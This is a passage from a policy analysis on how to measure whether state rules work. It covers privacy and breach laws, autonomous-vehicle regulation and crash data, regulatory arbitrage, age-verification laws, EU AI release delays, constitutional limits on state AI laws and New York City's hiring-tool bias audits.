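Identity theft is easier to count, but preventing it is still hard to value. The Journalist's Resource reports that Romanosky and colleagues valued the 6.1 percent reduction at about $93 million, based on the number of thefts victims reported to the FTC. In the 2011 post, Romanosky instead started from a rough estimate of all losses from identity theft, assumed that breaches caused a fifth of them, and arrived at $480 million. The post leaves open whether the benefit exceeds companies' compliance costs.

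The FTC had collected only a few years of identity-theft data when California's law, the first of its kind, took effect in 2003. Kesari had to leave that law out because there was too little earlier data for a reliable comparison. Romanosky and colleagues support a proposal to make banks publish their own records of identity theft, which would give researchers better data than complaints. To find out whether an AI rule prevents harm, regulators would similarly need to start measuring the harm before the rule takes effect.

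When data on outcomes are missing, people tend to draw lessons from the text of the laws. In June 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, compared 21 broad state privacy laws to advise Congress on a national one. Its report, *The State of Privacy*, recommends several provisions that most of these laws share. For instance, all 21 exclude data that can't be linked to a person, and 18 require consent to use sensitive data but let people opt out of most other uses. ITIF supports these choices by arguing, for example, that they leave room for innovation, but it doesn't measure how the laws affected residents. The agreement among states adds little evidence for the provisions, because many legislatures borrowed heavily from California's or Virginia's law.

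Although most of the states, 12 of 21, let people opt out of all covered data sharing at once, ITIF advises Congress to leave this out to protect businesses that rely on advertising. It also advises against letting consumers sue, because meritless lawsuits could be expensive for companies. That cost may be real, but Kesari estimates that reported identity theft fell 3.4 percent under breach laws that let consumers sue, which suggests that the right to sue also has a benefit.

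## State rules for self-driving cars

Researchers can count the harms from self-driving cars more easily than the harms that privacy laws address, because crashes cause visible damage, police and insurers already record them, and human drivers provide a baseline. These cars use an automated driving system, an AI that does all the driving under set conditions, such as on mapped city streets. Driver-assistance features, by contrast, still need a person to watch the road. California and Arizona have hosted automated cars for about a decade under very different rules, so they look like a promising pair to compare.

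### Permits in California, written statements in Arizona

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, oversees vehicle safety, while states traditionally regulate drivers and traffic. An automated car blurs this division because the vehicle is also the driver. In April 2025, NHTSA made it easier to put unconventional designs on the road by opening its exemption programme to automated vehicles built in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

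California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. Under rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must test with a safety driver first, then without one, and drive 50,000 miles at each stage before moving on. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and the way they operate it are safe (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The new rules leave in place the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026)).

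California's new rules also allow heavy self-driving trucks, which must drive 500,000 miles at each stage. At least 100,000 of those miles must be in California. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the rest can come from other jurisdictions if the driving conditions are comparable and the company provides equivalent safety data.

Arizona requires much less. Its governor issued an executive order on automated vehicles in 2015 and another in March 2018, and the legislature put much of the second into law in 2021 (Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*). A company that wants to run cars without a driver must file a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that the cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe condition if the system fails. If it doesn't, the state can immediately order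 it to stop (Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles*). The Goldwater Institute, which supports this approach, counts 13 companies with permission to test or operate and calls the data reporting requirements minimal.

Texas's rules have moved somewhat closer to California's. Since 28 May 2026, companies that operate automated vehicles commercially have needed a state authorization, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. They must also file a plan for first responders, carry insurance and fit a device that records data for retrieval after a crash (Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026)). Texas does not require a set number of test miles.

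### Uber's move and the Tempe crash

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in San Francisco without a California testing permit. It argued that it didn't need one because a person at the wheel supervised each car. The state DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and within days Uber shipped them to Arizona, which required no permit. Economists call such a move to more lenient rules regulatory arbitrage.

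On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact.

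The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed how Uber managed risk. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking during tests, and rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators looking at their phones. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Arizona had no application process where an official might have asked how Uber kept its operators attentive.

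This finding suggests how Arizona's rule could have contributed to the crash, but it doesn't establish that California's rule would have prevented it. California required trained operators who actively monitored the car, but it didn't require two per car. Uber already had a policy against using phones, so another promise on an application form might not have changed much. A company willing to leave a state to avoid a permit may also take more risks wherever it operates. And a single death is very weak evidence about rates. If test cars in both states had driven equally far and been equally dangerous, there would still have been an even chance that the death happened in Arizona.

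In Pennsylvania, where Uber had also been testing, state officials told the NTSB that the crash significantly shaped the guidance they published in July 2018. For tests above 25 miles per hour, the state asked for a second operator in the front seat or enhanced training for a lone operator. Companies did not have to apply for a permit, but all six testing in the state did. Arizona barred Uber from testing but, as of November 2019, had not changed its rules for other companies.

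Governments can learn from a careful investigation even without a comparison group. The NTSB could show which safeguards were missing before the Tempe crash and how each might have helped, but it couldn't estimate how many crashes a rule requiring them would prevent, or whether the benefit would justify the cost.

### Disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public data on self-driving cars came from California's annual disengagement reports. A disengagement occurred when the system shut off because it detected a failure, or when safety required the test driver to take control. Companies reported how many miles their test cars had driven in autonomous mode, how often the system disengaged and why. Anyone could rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

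The ranking was misleading because companies had to judge when safety required a driver to take over. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 test miles. One tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble and reports 50 disengagements, while the other tells them to wait and reports 5. The second company looks ten times better, although its cars may be no safer and its tests are probably more dangerous. The NTSB cited a similar criticism of the software, that a developer could reduce its count by letting the system keep driving in situations where a more cautious design would hand over control.

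Some miles are also harder to drive than others. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads should have fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco, even with identical software. The reports also covered only vehicles under a testing permit, so they left out commercial robotaxis.

California dropped the requirement in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report their total mileage, system failures and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. For test vehicles, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The rule defines hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres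 per second squared for at least half a second.

Two companies using this definition will count the same manoeuvre the same way, which they might not have done with a disengagement. A company could still improve its figures by making its cars slower to brake, but it would then risk more collisions, which it must also report. Immobilizations are closer to a harm that residents notice. During a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such events only from social media and the news.

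### One national definition of a crash

Similarly, if states define a crash differently, a simple comparison of their crash counts will partly measure differences in reporting rules. California has required companies testing automated cars to report any property damage since 2014, while Arizona in 2019 imposed no special conditions on tests with an operator on board. In California and Texas, human drivers must report a crash to police if the damage exceeds $1,000, but the threshold in Arizona's data was $300.

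In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report crashes on public roads anywhere in the country. A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as an impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. A company whose automated car knocks over a cyclist therefore files the same kind of report in Phoenix as in San Francisco.

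NHTSA has amended the order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The second amendment introduced a five-day deadline for some crashes involving automated systems, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). The third, in force since 16 June 2025, removed the remaining one-day deadline, so companies now have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle tow or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. They report lesser crashes monthly, generally only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order expires three years after it was issued, but California's new rules require companies to keep reporting in the federal format even if the federal requirement ends.

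The new threshold removes many trivial reports, but it also means that totals from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable. A state that introduced a rule that summer could see fewer reported crashes even if the rule had no effect. Consumer Reports also complains in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amendment doesn't meaningfully address underreporting by companies.

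The larger gap is mileage, which the federal order doesn't require companies to report. The California Assembly's paper counts 1,352 reported crashes in California since 2021, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but nobody can turn these totals into crash rates without knowing how far the cars drove. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies publish little or nothing, so researchers can't tell how often their cars crash (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). California's new mileage requirement should let researchers calculate crash rates there.

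Even with a common definition, companies fill in the same form differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, owned by General Motors, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the reports marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. Tows can also mislead researchers about how serious a crash was. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Fleet operators collect any car that can't drive itself away, so a tow may mean only that a sensor was damaged.

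### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. The most useful outside study of its safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the narrative of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They compared the 64 Waymo crashes that qualified with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

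Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, which the company updates regularly, covers far more driving, with 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in the same four cities and Atlanta. It focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

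| Study | Outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Police-reportable crashes | 68% lower | 60–75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes with injuries | 81% lower | 68–89% lower |
| Waymo | Crashes with injuries | 82% lower | 79–85% lower |
| Waymo | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% lower | 77–85% lower |
| Waymo | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower | 85–99% lower |

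The intervals in Waymo's rows are approximate and are calculated from the company's crash counts. They account for random variation in those counts but treat the human rate as exact. The last row is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had.

The choice of human baseline can affect the results more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars with an estimated 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which raises its baseline by about half. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area. Both studies find a large advantage for Waymo, but the exact percentage for one city isn't very reliable.

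Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often automated and human crashes cause injury. Empty cars don't explain the lower rate of police-reportable crashes, which count whether or not anyone is hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a better record than that average doesn't mean that Waymo's cars drive better than a careful person.

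Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims. The differences were almost as large when the comparison was with drivers of new cars with modern driver-assistance features.

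Jang included companies that don't publish mileage by studying what kinds of crashes occur instead of how many. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for every vehicle struck. Driverless cars struck another vehicle from behind only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck (95 percent interval, 5 to 23). This suggests that they are good at avoiding the car in front, but it doesn't show whether they crash more or less often overall. Most of the cars in the data were Waymo's, and the interval is much wider without them.

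### What these studies reveal about the rules

Studies provide strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. But they compare the cars with human drivers in the same cities, so they don't show whether a state's rules work. To test a rule, researchers would have to compare automated cars in states that have it with automated cars in states that don't.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 1.10 police-reportable crashes per million miles in Phoenix, under Arizona's light rules, and 1.56 in San Francisco, under California's permits. This difference doesn't show that light rules are safer, because San Francisco's streets are different and, with only 31 crashes in one city and 25 in the other, chance could easily explain the gap. Waymo's newer data contain about 52 injury crashes in Phoenix and 55 in San Francisco, far fewer than the roughly 220 expected incidents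 per group that the earlier power calculation required to detect a rule that prevents a quarter of them.

Waymo is also the wrong company for studying the effect of permits, because it would probably meet any state's conditions. Permits work largely by keeping unsafe companies off the road or making them improve, so they should matter most for weaker companies, whose mileage data researchers usually don't have. Permits may also do harm that crash reports don't capture. If an automated car is much safer than the human driver it replaces, a rule that delays it by a year allows some crashes that the car would have prevented.

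In 2019 the NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had used safety data to test how well state rules worked. The more recent studies by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo and Jang don't test this either. Texas may offer a better opportunity, because researchers could compare crash rates there before and after May 2026 with those in Arizona, using the same federal definition. But companies had known about the Texas law since 2025 and could prepare for it. There are also few crashes to compare, since Waymo's cars were in only about 11 injury crashes over 21 million miles in Austin.

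### The suspension of Cruise

California's treatment of Cruise is evidence of how a permit system works after something goes wrong. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise offer rides around the clock in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. Instead, it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

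On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, amid allegations that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

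California could therefore take a large company off the road within weeks. But Arizona also barred Uber after the Tempe crash, even though it had never issued the company a permit. The two states differed much more in what they asked of companies beforehand than in what they did after a serious crash. The Cruise case also suggests that a regulator who relies on a company's account of an incident needs some way to check it.

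The suspension's effect on safety is unknown. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, but couldn't calculate a rate without the company's mileage. Researchers also can't use Cruise's cars in Texas or Arizona to estimate what would have happened without the suspension, because the company stopped driverless operations there too.

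California's 2026 rules give the DMV the smaller penalties it lacked in August 2023. It can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, service area or the weather its cars drive in, or require a safety driver. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, although the rules set no penalty for the violation. Partial restrictions may be easier to study than a complete shutdown. If the DMV banned a company's cars from one district at night, researchers could compare blocked roads and crashes there with those in similar districts where the cars kept running.

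## Regulatory arbitrage, circumvention and worldwide compliance

Each automated car crash happens in one state, so researchers know which state's rules applied. But a chatbot serves people in every state, and one state's rule can change what its developer and users do elsewhere. A company may respond with regulatory arbitrage, either by moving an activity to a place with more lenient rules, as Uber did with its test cars, or by reorganizing so that a subsidiary there offers the product.

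Companies can also withdraw or delay a product where a rule applies, or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Users may get around a rule even when the company obeys it.

### What each response does to an estimate

Suppose states A and B have equal populations and only A adopts a rule. The table shows what the difference-in-differences estimate would be for each response if it changed the recorded figures by 10 incidents a year.

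| Response to A's rule | Recorded change in A | Recorded change in B | Estimated effect | True change in the two states together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies move a harmful activity from A to B | −10 | +10 | −20 | 0 |
| Companies withdraw a product from A | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Users in A appear to be in B | −10 | +10 | −20 | 0 |
| Companies comply in both states | −10 | −10 | 0 | −20 |

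When an activity moves, the comparison counts each incident twice, once as a fall in A and once as a rise in B. A law that moves m incidents therefore seems to prevent 2m. If the law also prevents p incidents outright, then:

estimated effect = −(p + m) − m = −(p + 2m)

The true change is −p. If p = 5 and m = 10, the law seems to prevent 25 incidents but prevents only 5.

Adding more comparison states removes only part of this error. If the 10 incidents spread evenly over ten states, each state gains one, and the law seems to prevent 16 incidents (5 + 10 + 1). The 10 that moved out of A still count as prevented. To correct this, researchers would have to add up the incidents in A and in the states that received the displaced ones, then compare the total with places too distant to receive any.

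If a company withdraws its product from A, the estimate for A may be accurate, but it measures the effect of losing the product. A state whose market is too big for the company to give up might get a safer product instead, and the results could be quite different. If the company only delays the product, the effect may disappear when the product arrives.

When users in jurisdiction A hide their location, a data set based on the apparent location of their devices assigns their incidents to jurisdiction B, even though the incidents happen in A. A rule that prevented no incidents could then appear to have prevented 20.

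Worldwide compliance hides a rule's effect. If companies follow one state's rule in another state too, the rule changes outcomes in both, and comparing the two states shows no effect. If companies comply only partly in the other state, the comparison underestimates the effect. This happened with the GDPR, when websites cut their use of outside vendors even for visitors the law didn't cover.

### Age-verification laws for adult websites

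The best evidence on how these responses combine comes from laws about pornography. Since January 2023, 25 US states have begun to require adult websites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest of these websites, blocked all visitors from most of these states. It stayed open in Louisiana, which had an unusual official process that could confirm a visitor's age without revealing much else. XVideos, a major rival whose parent company is in the Czech Republic, didn't comply in any of these states.

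Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to compare states that had age verification laws with synthetic controls. They registered their predictions and main analysis after seeing the results for Louisiana, so the registration is mainly a safeguard for the later states. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Searches for XVideos were 48.1 percent higher, and those for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, were 23.6 percent higher.

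The timing supports the conclusion that the laws caused these changes. According to the preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), searches for Pornhub fell sharply in nearly every state when its law took effect. The exception was Texas, where litigation delayed the law and searches fell after the court reversed the hold and Pornhub left. The team also repeated the analysis with other reasonable methods and control groups, and the 3,200 estimates remained consistent with its predictions.

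But search data can't show how much people's total use changed. Google reports each term relative to its own peak, so nobody can subtract the 48 percent rise from the 51 percent fall. Someone who searches for a VPN may never use one. Google also locates searches by internet address, which makes the data least reliable for people who hide their location.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems by measuring the time people spent on adult sites. They used records from 2022 to 2024 on about 550,000 internet users who had agreed to let a market research company track their browsing. The company knew each person's location from registration details, so hiding an internet address didn't change the state recorded for that person. They compared each state that lost access to Pornhub with states that hadn't yet lost it or never did, from 16 weeks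 before the change to 8 weeks after.

Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued on restricted sites, which Brown and colleagues attribute to users hiding their location. About 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones, and only the last 10 disappeared. They found no sign that people shifted to obscure sites outside the top 25.

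A narrow outcome measure can be misleading. Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, but time on all adult sites fell by only 8 percent. Comparing restricted sites with unrestricted ones would also exaggerate the effect. Weekly use of the restricted sites fell by 0.98 minutes per device, and use of the others rose by 0.49 minutes. The difference is 1.47 minutes, three times the true reduction of 0.49 minutes, which matches the formula p + 2m when p and m are equal.

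Neither study shows whether the laws protected children, which was their purpose. The search data don't include age, and the browsing panel contains only adults. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence and found that adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, which might suggest a small effect on teenagers. But use fell more on desktop computers in households with children than in those without, which might suggest a larger one. The panel also misses private browsing, and 87 percent of its devices are desktops, although most visits to Pornhub come from phones.

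A state that restricts companion chatbots for teenagers could see a similar pattern. If regulators counted only conversations on services that complied, they would miss teenagers who switched to services that didn't. The number who switch would depend on how good the alternatives are and whether the state can enforce its rule against foreign companies.

### AI products that reach Europe late

Companies have also withheld AI products from places with strict rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Eleven percent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

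GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found mainly to regulation. Most of the regulatory barriers came from data protection law, especially limits on training models with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the act's provisions on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and regulators couldn't yet enforce them.

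The EU had more delays than the UK, even though their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, some of the delay came from uncertainty, which clearer guidance could reduce without weakening the law. Delays have become less common, and GovAI found none among models released to the public in the first five months of 2026.

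Other accounts make late releases sound much more common. Euronews (2025) reported that major technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after the United States. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* lists Meta's chatbot, which came 18 months late, and Google's AI search summaries, which came nine months late and at first reached only eight member states. GovAI's count of model releases can miss delays like these because they affect products built on models. But TechRepublic chose these examples because they were late, so they don't show how often delays happen.

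The companies' motives for delaying products are hard to verify. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of doing so to make a political point, while the companies say they are being careful. Both could be true in different cases. Google had a specific reason to postpone its Bard chatbot, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. When Apple held back AI features and blamed the EU's competition rules, Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, asked whether Apple also had strategic reasons. GovAI used public sources to assign causes, so its figure of 56 may partly reflect what companies chose to say.

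Release delays make it harder to compare AI harms in Europe and the United States, because people may be using different models on the same date. Researchers also can't assume that a delayed model was entirely absent from Europe. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but software developers there could build it into their own products from the first day.

### Threats to leave and actual moves

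AI developers that have moved because of a rule are much harder to find. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Days later he said it had no plans to leave. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis worried that the state's 2024 law would deter the industry, and dozens of small businesses and start-ups shared that concern, according to a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The law never took effect, so these predictions weren't tested. xAI also objected to the law, and responded by suing.

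Surveys of regulatory burdens don't measure relocation either. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, describes a trade group's survey in which nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies and 44 percent of small American ones said regulation had delayed their product development. Even if European rules caused the whole difference, it wouldn't show that companies were leaving.

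AI developers often have little to gain by moving. Uber could avoid California's permit rule by moving its self-driving cars out of the state because the rule applied to cars on California roads. If a rule instead covers any model offered to a state's residents, a developer that moves its offices to Nevada must still comply or stop serving the state. Relocation should therefore be a bigger concern for rules about where an activity takes place, such as limits on data centres. Companies are more likely to respond to rules about what they may sell by withdrawing from the market or complying worldwide.

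### How far a state's law can reach

States may want to prevent these responses by regulating conduct elsewhere, but the Constitution limits their power to do so. Courts have long held that the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states, also restricts state laws when Congress hasn't acted. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) divides it into three principles: states may not discriminate against other states' businesses, regulate beyond their borders, or burden interstate trade excessively.

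Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that some state AI laws unconstitutionally reach beyond the state's borders. A developer can't train a separate model for each state, so a New York law that changes training would affect people everywhere, including those who can't vote in New York. Frazier accepts that scholars and courts disagree about which part of the Constitution prohibits such laws, and that the line between valid and invalid laws is hard to draw.

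The best reply comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement, which imposed costs on farmers in other states. The producers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere, and the justices unanimously refused. The Constitution doesn't protect a company's preferred way of running a national business, and Goldsmith and Volokh (2023) explain in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that the producers could still give all their pigs more space, separate the pigs meant for California, or leave that market.

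Goldsmith and Volokh add that internet companies can usually tell which state a user is in and adapt their services. This is a strong argument for rules on how AI is used, since a company can show a disclosure only to people in Utah. It doesn't solve Frazier's problem with training, because knowing where users are doesn't let a company split one training run into fifty, one for each state. But the pork decision largely resolves that problem. The Court upheld California's law even though a farmer in another state may have to rebuild a barn to keep selling there. Similarly, a developer that refuses to change its training can keep its model out of the state.

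Frazier's point could still matter under the test for excessive burdens. A state law that treats all businesses alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that challenges to state AI laws will therefore depend on concrete evidence about the cost or feasibility of compliance. An expensive change to training would be such evidence. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* replies that AI affects interstate commerce and speech much more than earlier technologies did, but that doesn't show how much a particular law burdens interstate commerce.

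In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of a new Utah law, which KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit* describes as targeting companies that let residents get around age checks. The judge blocked it for unconstitutionally burdening interstate commerce, according to *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked* (Fisher, 2026). A site that is liable for visitors whose true location it can't see may have to check the age of every visitor in the country.

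Courts have not yet settled how this doctrine applies to AI developers. The Department of Justice told its AI task force to challenge state laws on interstate-commerce grounds, among others. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, xAI's suit against Colorado also argued that the state was regulating AI development beyond its borders. Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled. In Minnesota, xAI is relying only on the First Amendment.

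The state laws that are easiest to defend in court also tend to be the easiest to study, because companies can follow them in one state without changing their products elsewhere.

### Whether standards fall or rise

Some people fear that governments will weaken their rules to attract or keep companies, while others expect large markets to raise standards elsewhere. The Brussels effect, whose American version is called the California effect, is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, either because companies follow them everywhere or because other governments copy them.

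The size of a market affects whether a company complies with its rules or leaves. Suppose a chatbot earns $100 million a year across the United States, spread evenly over the population, and complying with a safety rule costs $3 million a year however many states adopt it. California has about 12 percent of the population, so leaving would cost the company $12 million a year, more than complying. Wyoming has about 0.2 percent, so if it alone adopted the rule, leaving would cost only $0.2 million a year, less than complying. But if the company already complies in California, complying with the same rule in Wyoming adds almost no cost. And if running two versions costs more than giving everyone the safer one, the company will change its product nationwide.

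There is some evidence of this upward pull. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025), which opposes the trend, notes that officials in New York, New Jersey and Maryland have celebrated adopting California's standards. New York also aligned its law on developers of the most capable models with California's. But copied laws don't show that companies changed their products in states without such laws.

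A large market doesn't guarantee compliance, either. Pornhub left Texas and Florida, two of the most populous states. Meta withheld or delayed about a quarter of its releases in the EU, which has more people than the United States. The $3 million fixed cost in the example doesn't account for customers who would stop using a product rather than verify their age, or for the legal risk when a company can't tell what a rule requires.

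The EU also provides evidence of downward pressure. It delayed some provisions of the AI Act and weakened others after businesses and policymakers argued that the law made European companies less competitive, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*. Song (2026) reports in the Korean outlet Wikitree that duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products start in August 2028. But the changes weren't a response to arbitrage in the narrow sense, because moving abroad wouldn't free companies from the act if they still sold AI systems in the EU.

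So far, fear of losing business has weakened AI rules more than actual relocations have. Governments have reason to be sceptical of threats to leave, especially when a rule applies to sales in a large market, but they should take seriously the risk that companies will delay or withhold products. If a legislature gives in before its rule takes effect, it never finds out whether the threat was real.

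## Studies of rules on how AI is used

Some rules on the use of AI have taken effect despite objections from companies, and researchers have begun to study them. Most of their findings are about compliance, because audits and notices are easier to count than unfair rejections or harm to children.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools to score or select people for hiring or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex and race. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

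The audit compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has complied, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

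Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule a conclusion reached another way. If two companies use the same software, one that gives its score half the weight in decisions must commission an audit, but one that gives the score 30 percent and the interview 40 percent need not.

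### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. These figures measure compliance, and they look low given how common hiring software is. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of work.

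About 95 percent of these employers had no visible audit, but not all of them necessarily broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it has withheld or posted somewhere obscure. Only some of these explanations are breaches, and outsiders can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The 14 audits would mean full compliance if only 14 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but 10 percent compliance if 140 did.

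Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, but nobody could check whether this was true. One company said it had stopped using the regulated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. The law had changed what that company did, yet a count of audits would group it with companies that had ignored the law.

A regulator with access to company records could learn more, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. The department also checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem.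 The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, DLA Piper reports.

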